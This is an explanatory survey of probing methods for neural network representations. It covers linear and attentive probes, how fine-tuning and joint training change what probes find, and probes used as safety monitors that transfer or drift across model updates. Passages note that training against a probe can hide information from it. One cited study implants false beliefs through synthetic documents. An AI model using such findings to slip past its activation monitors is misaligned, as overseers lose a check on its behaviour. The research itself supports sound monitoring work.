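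Tuning more of a model can hurt when labels are scarce. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) found that tuning the last block usually helped masked autoencoders trained on few labels, but the largest one overfitted so badly that only a linear classifier was workable.

He and colleagues conclude that linear separability should not be the only measure of a representation. That is right for choosing a model to fine-tune. A researcher who wants to know what a linear classifier can read from the existing representation still needs the linear probe, even though it ranks the models differently than fine-tuning does.

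### What a better-designed probe recovers

A standard linear probe on an image model also uses only a small part of the representation. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each, plus one extra vector, the class token, that belongs to no patch. The probe usually takes only the class token as input. Contrastive training tends to gather information about the whole image in that token, whereas masked autoencoder training does not strongly encourage this.

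Attentive probes read all the patches and learn which to emphasise. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many designs and proposes a small one. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the patch vectors. The probe learns several query vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, and for each query j it computes

aⱼ = softmax(Xᵀuⱼ)

yⱼ = Wⱼ X aⱼ

The vector aⱼ gives each patch a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The product Xaⱼ is the weighted average of the patches, which the learned matrix Wⱼ transforms into yⱼ. A linear classifier takes all the yⱼ, concatenated, as input. The model stays frozen, but the probe isn't linear, because the weights on the patches depend on the image.

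| Pretrained model | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, small | 47.4% | 64.6% | 80.6% |
| Masked autoencoder, base | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Masked autoencoder, large | 76.0% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| SimMIM, base | 51.5% | 65.1% | 83.8% |
| DINO, base | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 74.3% | 75.1% | 77.7% |

SimMIM also learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, while DINO and BYOL learn to represent the whole image. For the base masked autoencoder, the attentive probe closes half of the 15.9-point gap to fine-tuning. For DINO, it closes only 0.5 points of a 5.5-point gap. The base masked autoencoder ranks behind both DINO and BYOL with a linear probe, overtakes BYOL with an attentive probe, and is ahead of both after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned figures come from the models' original papers, which used different training set-ups,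 so small differences in the last column may not be meaningful.

A large part of the improvement on the base masked autoencoder comes from learning which patches to attend to. A linear classifier on the plain average of the patches scored 66.7%. Replacing the average with one learned query, which adds only 768 parameters, raised this to 71.7%, and twelve queries with their matrices reached 75.1%.

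Another variation added a learned matrix between the plain average and the classifier, and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. But a matrix followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier, so both probes can represent the same rules. The extra 1.3 points must come from differences in training. Differences of about a point between probes are therefore weak evidence about a representation, even when the dataset is very large. He et al. likewise found that linear probes needed quite different training settings from fine-tuning, including no penalty on large weights.

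For the base models, the linear probe has about 0.8 million trainable parameters, the attentive probe 1.4 million and full fine-tuning 87 million. Storing representations for an attentive probe takes much more space than storing one class token per image, because the probe needs every patch vector. A 224-by-224 image has 196 patches with 768 numbers each, for a total of 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the colour values in the image.

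*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weight matrices. The best version reached 76.7% with 1.95 million parameters, about a point above the attentive probe, and combining LoRA with an attentive probe did slightly better. All of these results are well below the 83.6% reported for full fine-tuning, so for this model a better probe recovers only some of the accuracy that a linear probe misses.

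### Predicting fine-tuned scores from probes

Probe scores can still help predict fine-tuning results if researchers don't use them directly as a ranking. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, studied 25 language models. Five were standard models, including RoBERTa, and the other twenty were copies they damaged by further training on scrambled text. They probed all twelve layers of each model for seven grammatical and semantic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, which gave 84 probe accuracies per model. They also fine-tuned every model on six other tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection.

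For each of these tasks, they fitted a linear regression to predict a model's fine-tuned score from just three of its probe accuracies. The best sets of three gave a typical prediction error 42% to 81% lower than three random numbers did.

This is compatible with the failures of probes as rankings, because the regression fits a weight for each probe, and that weight can be negative. For sentiment, the best set of probes tested for the subject's number at layer 1, swapped words at layer 3 and swapped clauses at layer 10. None of these measures sentiment, so they presumably reflect broader differences between the models that also affect fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues warn that the layers most useful for prediction are not necessarily those where a property is easiest to decode. Their models were also fairly similar to one another, whereas the masked autoencoder and MoCo v3 were pretrained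 in very different ways.

The reported improvement is probably overstated. For each task, Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 sets of three probes from the 84 and reported the best. Cross-validation protects each regression from overfitting, but it doesn't correct for this search, and they did not run a similar search over the random numbers. With only 25 models, some sets will do well by luck. Most of the models are also damaged copies, so probes that merely detect the damage could predict worse fine-tuning. Testing the chosen probes on new, undamaged models would show how much of the improvement is real.

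Probing can take much less compute than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 GPU hours, while probing took 0.7 GPU hours to compute and store the representations and 1.3 CPU hours to train the probes. The saving depends on storing the representations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated about 22 GPU days for their probes, which trained for up to 40 passes through the full datasets, and about 7 GPU days for their largest set of fine-tuning runs.

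## Probe results before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a model new parameters and therefore new representations, so a probe on the tuned model describes these and not the original ones.

Researchers can compare the original and tuned models by fitting a new probe to the tuned model, which tests whether the property is still decodable. They can also apply the original model's probe to the tuned model without changing the probe's weights, which tests whether the property is still encoded in the same direction. The refitted and unchanged probes can have very different scores.

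### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer represents four inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and that the label is "yes" when the first number is positive. A probe whose score is x₁ gets all four right. Fine-tuning then rotates every representation by an angle θ:

(x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ, x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ)

The unchanged probe still reads the first number, which is now a mixture of x₁ and x₂. A refitted probe can recover x₁ by using the weights (cos θ, sin θ).

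| Rotation | Score of the unchanged probe | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | x₁ | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 0.87x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 100% | 100% |
| 60° | 0.5x₁ − 0.87x₂ | 50% | 100% |
| 90° | −x₂ | 50% | 100% |
| 180° | −x₁ | 0% | 100% |

The rotation loses no information. It need not change the model's behaviour either, because fine-tuning can also adjust the next layer's weights to cancel it, as with Lee and Kondor's two models, whose outputs agree. So a probe trained before fine-tuning and left unchanged can fall to chance even when the model's outputs are the same as before.

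A rotation hurts an unchanged probe to the extent that it brings variation unrelated to the label into the probe's score, so the damage depends on more than the angle. If x₂ were 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 1 or −1, the unchanged probe would still get every input right at 60°, because x₂ could change its score by at most 0.09.

If a probe trained before fine-tuning still scores high on the fine-tuned model without being refitted, the property is still decodable, because a refitted probe could use the same weights. If it scores low, the property may or may not still be decodable, and the probe has to be refitted to find out.

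### Refitted probes on BERT and its relatives

Early before-and-after studies refitted their probes after fine-tuning. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained 390 linear probes on 12 pretrained and fine-tuned encoders. The encoders came from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer. The fine-tuning tasks included judging whether a sentence is acceptable English and whether a film review is positive. One probing task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

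The probes take as input either the vector of the sentence's first token, which the fine-tuning head also uses, or the average of all the token vectors. The table gives the change in accuracy on swapped words, in percentage points.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | First token, layers 0–6 | First token, layers 7–12 | Average of tokens, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Acceptability | +0.07 | +4.73 | +1.45 |
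| RoBERTa | Acceptability | +0.58 | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| ALBERT | Acceptability | +1.55 | +3.39 | +0.66 |
| BERT | Film reviews | −1.02 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | −2.41 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | Film reviews | −1.94 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

The gains from acceptability training reflect little new grammatical knowledge, even though that task also depends on word order. Most of the information was already in the original model, spread over the sentence, and fine-tuning gathered more of it in the first token, which the head reads. The gains shrink by about two thirds or more when the probe reads the average of the tokens. A probe on the tuned model's first token beat a probe on the average of the original model's tokens in only very few cases.

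Mosbach and colleagues found support for this in RoBERTa's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. After they fine-tuned the model to judge acceptability from the first token, that token's attention was spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers. The first token's attention changed much less when they fine-tuned with a head that used the average of the token vectors instead.

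The drops in probe accuracy after training on film reviews are harder to explain away, because they remain when the probe uses the average. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning removed the information or only made it inaccessible to a linear probe. They also put the original word-prediction head back on the tuned encoders and found that it predicted hidden words less well, especially after training on film reviews. But that head was not retrained on the changed representations, so its errors also cannot show whether the information was removed.

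Replacing the last tuned layers with the original ones undid much of the damage to word prediction, which fits the probe results showing that the higher layers change most. Merchant and colleagues reached the same conclusion about BERT in 2020. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) cites their work for this conclusion and for the finding that fine-tuning does not lose linguistic information. Merchant and colleagues also found that tuning BERT to parse sentences improved probe results for phrase structure, which they attributed to better linguistic knowledge. The results with averaged tokens are a reason to be cautious about that kind of explanation.

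Fine-tuning can change the higher layers' representations more than the lower layers' without changing their weights more. ALBERT's layers all share one set of weights, so fine-tuning changes every layer's weights equally. Its probe scores still changed more at the higher layers, presumably because small changes accumulate as the sentence passes through the model.

### How fine-tuning moves the labels

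Zhou and Srikumar looked at the positions of the representations themselves. Their method divides the labelled examples into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and the regions the clusters span do not overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. They also fitted new probes before and after tuning, using networks with two hidden layers. These are the results for the last layer of the smallest BERT they studied:

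| Task | Clusters before | Clusters after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Function of a preposition | 402 | 40 | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| Type of question | 399 | 51 | 68.1% | 84.0% |

For parts of speech and prepositions, fine-tuning made the arrangement far simpler but hardly changed the probe's accuracy, because the probe was nonlinear and could already separate the classes in the more complicated arrangement. A linear probe's accuracy would probably have improved more, so the apparent effect of fine-tuning depends on the probe's capacity.

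In the larger BERT-base, the labels were already linearly separable for four of the five tasks. Fine-tuning still pushed the clusters for these tasks further apart. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that wider gaps allow more classifiers to fit the training data, which may help on new examples.

Fine-tuning for one task can also narrow the gaps between another task's labels. Researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on several tasks and fitted a new probe for preposition function each time.

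| Fine-tuned on | Average change in a label's distance to its nearest neighbour | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75% |
| Function of a preposition | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Semantic role of a preposition | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Part of speech | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same tag, so fine-tuning on it rewards the model for giving them similar representations. After this tuning, the labels were still linearly separable in the training data, but the probe scored 4.5 points lower on new examples. A distinction was lost completely in the two-bit example, but this result shows that a refitted probe's score can also fall when the gaps between labels only narrow.

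Zhou and Srikumar conclude that even the higher layers largely keep their original structure. They compared the distances between every pair of labels before and after tuning and found a correlation above 0.5. But rotating a whole representation leaves every distance unchanged, so in the two-dimensional example the correlation would be 1 at 90°, where the unchanged probe is at chance. The correlation measures whether the labels keep their relative positions, but an unchanged probe works only if they also stay in roughly the same place.

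### Moving a probe to a model's successors

The question has become practical because developers use probes to monitor deployed models and often replace those models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to predict text. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled model, made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

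The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is a safe one. Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of prompt it had not seen. He also measured the angle between the two models' safety directions, which run from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The scores are AUROCs:

| Base model | Probe on base | Distilled: rotation | Unchanged | Refitted | Chat: rotation | Unchanged | Refitted |
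|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The unchanged probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models. The refitted probes did better than the unchanged ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, a small difference that a comparison with the base models alone would miss.

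Rotations of this size should do little harm. Suppose that the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round Gaussian clouds. Seen along a direction at an angle θ to the line between their centres, the distance between the centres shrinks by a factor of cos θ while the spread stays the same. If d is that distance divided by the spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A refitted probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has d = 2.33. An unchanged probe at 30° would keep 87% of that and score 0.92. At 60° it would score 0.79, and at 90° it would be guessing.

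On the distilled models, the unchanged probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is in directions the probe does not use, as with the nearly constant second number in the two-dimensional example. The evidence for this is weak, because the uncertainty within each model family is large and the probes on the chat models sometimes kept more than predicted and sometimes less. The rotation was also not specific to safety, since directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts under distillation.

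A probe that relies partly on alarming wording could transfer easily, because every successor receives the same words. Tsatsos tested this with a second set of prompts, including 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. On these and a set of toxic prompts, the Llama probe scored 0.669 on its own base model, barely above the 0.640 of a classifier given only the text. The probe's successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that the successors preserve a concept of harm.

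The threshold for raising an alarm may transfer less well than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, so if all the scores rise together, it stays the same while more prompts cross a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a less favourable result by Das and Fioretto, who moved probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version and found lower accuracy at most layers. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the threshold, which may help explain the difference.

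### Drift and loss

Some unchanged probes fail much more severely. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps of the model. The paper then fitted an affine map from the later model's representations to the earlier model's on the same inputs, without using labels. Applying this map to the new representations restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift, so the change also involved stretching or shearing.

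A linear probe stays linear under an affine change of coordinates, so the recovery shows that the property was still linearly decodable and only its representation had moved. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by refitting probes, which recovered most of the performance that unchanged probes had lost after fine-tuning. The loss depended on the match between the tuning and the probe, with tuning aimed at privacy hurting probes for private information most.

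Sometimes, though, fine-tuning is meant to change the very thing that a probe measures. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents that describe invented companies and AI systems as real. They compared this direct tuning with "grafting", in which they trained the weight changes on the base model and then added them to the chat model. Their probes learned to separate true from false statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts on the unmodified chat model, and they applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. The scores are again AUROCs:

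| Model | Statements | Unmodified | Tuned directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | General true or false | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | The same, after a generic system prompt | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | Whether something really exists | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General true or false | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | The same, after a generic system prompt | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
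| Llama-3.3-70B | Whether something really exists | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The general statements are a check on the probe. If the truth direction had simply rotated away, scores should have fallen on all kinds of statement, but on Qwen3-14B they fell most for existence. (The perfect starting scores are probably flattering. When Nutter and colleagues tested the Qwen probes on a kind of statement left out of training, the average was 0.947.)

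Qwen3-14B's own answers also changed. When asked whether Harry Potter is real or fictional, the unmodified model gave "real" a probability of 1%, while the directly tuned models gave it 55% on average. So part of the fall on existence statements probably reflects a change in what the model treats as true. The unchanged probe's score alone could not establish this, because the encoding of existence might have moved while the encoding of other facts did not. A refitted probe would test that possibility.

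### Tool-call errors

Refitted probes are also difficult to compare when the models come from different sources. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to detect errors in tool calls, the structured requests a language model uses to run external software. They fitted separate probes to each model. Among models with roughly 8 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was about 0.05 lower on four models tuned for tool use than on five tuned for general instructions.

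The general and tool-tuned models differ in pretraining as well as tuning. The general group consisted of Falcon, Granite, Ministral and Qwen models, while at least two of the tool-tuned models descend from Llama. The result therefore doesn't show that tool training makes errors harder for probes to detect, and Yeats and colleagues describe it as correlational.

They also compared two models from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B. Probes scored 0.90 to 0.95 on its general chat version and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3, which is tuned for tool use. This removes the difference in pretraining, but each probe still had to detect its own model's mistakes, and the mistakes were very different:

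| Model | Correct calls | Wrong data type | Wrong value | All other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.1% | 37.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% |
| Hermes-3 | 83.6% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

Nearly four fifths of the chat model's errors were of one kind, so its probe could do well by recognising that kind alone. That probe also had about 246 errors to learn from, compared with about 86 for Hermes-3's. Either difference could produce a large gap in AUROC even if the two models represented correctness equally clearly. Running the same tool calls, with the same labels, through both models would be a fairer comparison. However, both models were fine-tuned from the same base, so a before-and-after measurement would also need probes on that base model.

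### Reasoning back to the original model

Researchers often have only the tuned version of a model but want to know what the original encoded. They cannot determine this by refitting a probe on the tuned version. The probe may succeed because fine-tuning created the linear encoding, as it did for exclusive or in the two-bit example. It may also fail because fine-tuning removed or compressed something that the original encoded well, as part-of-speech tuning did to the functions of prepositions.

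Tsatsos's results give some idea of the size of the error. On XSTest, a probe refitted on a successor would have overstated the base model's score by 0.003 to 0.052. On the harder set of prompts, the error ranged from an understatement of 0.012 to an overstatement of 0.113, which occurred with the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B. These figures cover one property and two base-model lineages, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, so they cannot be used as a general correction.

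If fine-tuning updates only layers 20 and above, the representations below layer 20 are the same in the original and fine-tuned models, and so are the probe results there. If it updates all the layers, the studies of BERT suggest that a probe result from one model is more likely to hold for the other at lower layers than at higher ones, though it may not hold at any given layer.

A researcher who reuses a probe on the fine-tuned model without retraining it must first fit it to the original, so the results give firmer evidence about both models. If the probe predicts the property on held-out data from each model, the property can be decoded from both along the same direction. This test requires the original model's activations, and anyone who has those can also probe the original directly.

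## Training the model and the classifier together

Once a classifier's gradient reaches the model, training can change the model's representations to suit that classifier. As with fine-tuning, high accuracy then shows that the model can do the task after training on those labels, but not that it had learned anything relevant before that training.

### Shared layers that help or interfere

Multi-task learning uses this effect on purpose. Its usual design, known as hard parameter sharing, has shared layers and a separate head for each task. He and Choi (2021), in *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, credit this design to a 1993 paper by Richard Caruana, who developed the idea in a longer 1997 article, *Multitask Learning*. In the title of the 1993 paper, Caruana describes multi-task learning as a source of "inductive bias", meaning a preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well.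 Many representations may fit the labels of one task, and training on a second task as well can favour those that are useful for both.

Whether an added task helps the main one at a given training step depends on the directions of their gradients. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the main and added losses with respect to the shared parameters, and let λ be the weight on the added loss. A small step of size η changes the shared parameters by −η(g₁ + λg₂), which changes the main loss by about

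−η( ‖g₁‖² + λ g₁·g₂ )

The term ‖g₁‖² is the improvement from training on the main task alone. The added task speeds up this improvement if g₁·g₂ is positive and slows it down if g₁·g₂ is negative. If g₁·g₂ is below −‖g₁‖²/λ, the main loss goes up. This describes only the training loss over a single step. An added task can slow down the fit to the training data and still improve performance on new examples.

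Tasks can also interfere when the shared encoder has too few units. Suppose the encoder turns the bits a and b into a single number, from which two linear heads must predict a and b. If that number is 2a + b, the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) become 0, 1, 2 and 3. A threshold at 1.5 then predicts a perfectly, but a head for b gets at most three inputs right, because b alternates between 0 and 1 as the number rises. No other encoding into one number lets both heads predict perfectly. Each head has one threshold, and two thresholds divide a line into only three pieces, while the four inputs need four different pairs of predictions. A second unit removes the conflict because the encoder can then represent a and b separately.

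### The auxiliary head of Inception v3

Inception v3 has an auxiliary head at the end of a branch partway through the network. The head helps train the layers below it, and users can discard it after training. Alain and Bengio attached 17 probes to the network and blocked their gradients from reaching it.

The researchers wanted to know whether the auxiliary head was "leading training", meaning it had a lower error than the main head early on. Its error was lower, but "by just a little". They compared the two heads at four moments over two weeks of training and caution that the order might not hold at the end.

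Such a small difference is hard to interpret, because each probe used 1,000 features chosen at random from its layer. That would be a quarter of the features in a layer with 4,000, but only about 0.2% of those in a layer with 426,320. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that this favours the smaller layers and say they found no simple way to make the comparison fair.

The probes also showed that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, as they did in ResNet-50, which had a loss only on its final output. In Inception v3, the auxiliary loss directly trained the layers below its branch, so it may have caused some of the separability there. The probes' measurements are still correct for the network as it was trained. Training the same network without the branch and probing it again would show how much the branch contributed.

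### Five language tasks in one encoder

He and Choi trained BERT on five language tasks, hoping that one shared encoder could replace five separate ones. The tasks were to tag parts of speech, find names, link each word to the word it depends on, divide a sentence into nested phrases, and label semantic roles. They trained BERT on each task alone, on every pair, and on all five together. To stop any task from dominating, they rescaled the losses to similar sizes during training. The scores are averages over three runs, and the measure differs between tasks:

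| Task | Alone | Best pairing | Worst pairing | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 98.32 | 98.30 | 98.27 | 98.25 |
| Names | 89.04 | 89.43 | 88.38 | 88.94 |
| Dependencies | 94.24 | 94.12 | 94.04 | 93.84 |
| Phrases | 94.43 | 94.38 | 94.23 | 94.10 |
| Semantic roles | 82.93 | 83.17 | 82.05 | 82.30 |

Training on all five tasks gave a lower score than training on one task alone in every row of the table, though for names the difference is within the variation between runs. No pairing improved both tasks. Finding names improved when paired with three of the other four tasks, but those three got worse. He and Choi write that training on all five was worse than any other combination, but in the table the worst pairing scored even lower for names and semantic roles.

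To find out why, He and Choi looked at BERT's 144 attention heads, which compute attention in each layer and are separate from the tasks' output heads. They trained BERT again with a penalty for every attention head it used. Each task alone needed only 41% to 53% of the attention heads to score about as well as before. Different tasks used much the same ones, with a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 between any two tasks' use of them.

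This led He and Choi to propose the Stem Cell Hypothesis. They suggested that some attention heads are useful for many tasks, like stem cells that can develop into many kinds of tissue, but that joint training on very different tasks stops these heads from specialising in any. To test this, they applied probes with no trained parameters to every attention head after training. For dependencies, the probe checks whether the word that receives the most attention is correct, ignoring the direction of the link. For parts of speech, names and phrases, it averages the attention head's output over all examples of each label, then assigns each example to the label with the most similar average. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best attention head for each label.

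| Label | BERT before fine-tuning | Trained on its own task | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular common noun | 44.1 | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Adverb | 28.9 | 83.3 | 54.3 |
| Singular proper noun | 67.2 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Modal verb, such as "can" | 65.7 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| Noun phrase | 56.0 | 85.7 | 57.6 |
| Subject of a verb | 76.4 | 76.9 | 70.7 |
| Link to a preposition | 72.6 | 72.8 | 78.0 |

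Training on all five tasks together, rather than on one, improved the best attention head for none of the 49 part-of-speech tags, 2 of 18 kinds of name, 1 of 23 kinds of phrase and 10 of 44 dependency relations.

The task scores could not have shown this. Part-of-speech accuracy fell by only 0.07 points under joint training, while the best attention head's score for common nouns fell by 36.7 points. The tagging head trained together with the encoder, so it could adapt to wherever the information ended up. BERT also had no tagging head before fine-tuning, so the head could not be used to measure what training had changed. By contrast, the probes applied the same fixed rule to all three versions of the model.

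The jointly trained model's tagging head was still 98.25% accurate, so the fall for common nouns does not mean that the model had lost the information. The information was probably spread over several attention heads, and the probe used only one head at a time.

The probes have no trained parameters, but they use the labels to compute the averages, apparently on the same examples they then classify. If a label has only one example, the average is that example, so the probe is bound to get it right. This may be why some of the rarest labels scored 100% for every version of the model. The dependency probe also seems insensitive to training, since for 21 of the 44 relations the best attention head was more accurate before fine-tuning than after training on dependencies alone. The evidence that joint training prevents specialisation is therefore strongest for parts of speech.

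It is unclear whether competition for attention heads caused the lower task scores. With the penalty on attention heads, the jointly trained model used only 51% of them and did slightly better than without it on four of the five tasks. He and Choi suggest that the tasks all use similar attention heads and leave many others unused. But all five task heads take the same final vector for each word as input, so the tasks might instead be competing for space in that vector. Giving each task its own final layer above the shared ones would help distinguish these explanations.

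### Training an encoder to hide an attribute

Joint training can also remove information from a representation. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on Twitter messages to predict either sentiment or whether the message mentioned another user. They also trained an attached classifier, the adversary, to predict the author's race, gender or age from the encoder's output, while training the encoder to make those predictions fail. The aim was fairness, since a decision cannot depend on an attribute absent from the representation.

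The adversary's accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout training, which is chance level because the data were balanced, so by that measure the training worked. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, with the same architecture and data as the adversary. They did the same for encoders trained without an adversary.

| Main task | Attribute | Main task: no adversary | Main task: with adversary | New classifier: no adversary | New classifier: with adversary |
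|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, while the new classifier's was 56.0%. On messages that neither the encoder nor the adversary had seen, a new classifier reached 59.7%. The adversarial training had removed some of the information, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's accuracy. For gender and age, it lowered the new classifier's accuracy by only about 2 points.

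The new classifier is an ordinary probe, trained on a fixed representation. The adversary was trained on a representation that kept changing to make its predictions worse, which probably explains much of the difference. Elazar and Goldberg also trained new classifiers on 90% of the encoder's training messages and tested them on the other 10%. These classifiers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. Overfitting therefore does not explain the difference, because the scores should have been near 50% if the encoder had hidden the attribute only in the messages it was trained on.

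Elazar and Goldberg also tried stronger adversaries, but none prevented the leak completely. They conclude that the adversary's training score "cannot be trusted" without checking it against a separately trained classifier. More generally, training a model against a probe can make that probe's results unreliable.

Like any probe's, the new classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit on how much information remains. The race labels were themselves predicted from an author's location and choice of words, so part of what the encoders leaked was dialect. Race was the easiest attribute to predict from the text. A network trained directly to predict it reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age.

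### Designs between a probe and fine-tuning

Several methods that their designers call probes update part of the model, or change what goes into it. They can be placed on a rough scale:

| Design | What training changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The probe | All the model's weights and representations |
| Trained prefix | Vectors placed before the input | All the model's weights |
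| V-probing | A linear head and a small change to the input embeddings | The weights of every layer above the embeddings |
| Subnetwork probe | A head and the choice of which weights to set to zero | The values of the weights that remain |
| Adapters with a linear head | The head and small additions to the weight matrices | The original weights beneath the additions |
| Full fine-tuning | The head and every weight | Only the architecture |

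In every row below the first, the head reads representations that the original model does not produce for the original input. A good score may still be evidence about the original model, but what we can infer from it depends on the design and on what the score is compared with.

#### Changing the input embeddings

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems. The models solved about 99% of new problems that were no harder than the training problems, and almost never computed a quantity they didn't need. For example, if X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, finding Y requires X but not E. Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether a model has identified the necessary quantities before it starts writing its solution.

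An ordinary linear probe has no way of being told which quantity to report on. Ye and colleagues therefore cut off the text at the point of interest and appended the name of a quantity between two special markers. A linear head then read the last layer at the closing marker and predicted whether the quantity was necessary. Because the model had never seen such input, they also trained a change to its embedding matrix E, which has one row of d numbers for each of v possible tokens:

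E becomes E + UW, where U is v × 8 and W is 8 × d

The change to the embeddings has rank 8, so it can move them in only eight directions. It still has 8(v + d) trainable parameters. With GPT-2's usual vocabulary (v = 50,257) and embedding dimension (d = 768), that is about 408,000, compared with 769 for a yes-or-no linear probe. The change also applies to the problem's tokens, so every layer may represent the problem differently from before.

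For medium-difficulty problems that end with the question, the method identified necessary quantities with 99.8% accuracy when the solution took 15 steps, the most in training, and 94.7% when it took 23. Before the model had processed the question, the method could also identify whether one quantity depends on another. Always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time, but the method was at least 99.0% accurate on both the "yes" and the "no" cases.

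Ye and colleagues also ran the same procedure on a randomly initialised model, which did much worse. This shows that the pretrained weights matter, but it does not measure the gain over a plain probe. Measuring that gain would require training the head on the same extended input with the embeddings unchanged. As with trained prefixes, the procedure may also fail on a random model only because the model's layers contain nothing useful that a change of input could exploit.

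The evidence still supports the claim that the pretrained layers can determine whether a quantity is necessary when a slightly altered input names it. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the model has already computed the full list of necessary quantities by the end of the question. But every layer processes the quantity's name, with access to the whole problem, before the head receives any input. The model may therefore compute whether a quantity is necessary only when the input names it.

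The models' mistakes give some support to the stronger reading. When Ye and colleagues replaced the questions in some problems, the models sometimes computed quantities they didn't need. On medium-difficulty problems of this kind, V-probing correctly classified 93% to 96% of all quantities, but only 32% to 49% of the unnecessary ones that the model went on to compute. So the method often labelled an unnecessary quantity as necessary when the model was about to compute it. This is a correlation, but a head that had merely learned the correct answers from its labels would have no obvious reason to share the model's errors.

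#### Masking the model's weights

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, train a mask that sets some of a model's weights to zero and leaves the others at their pretrained values. If φ stands for the weights and Z for the mask, they minimise

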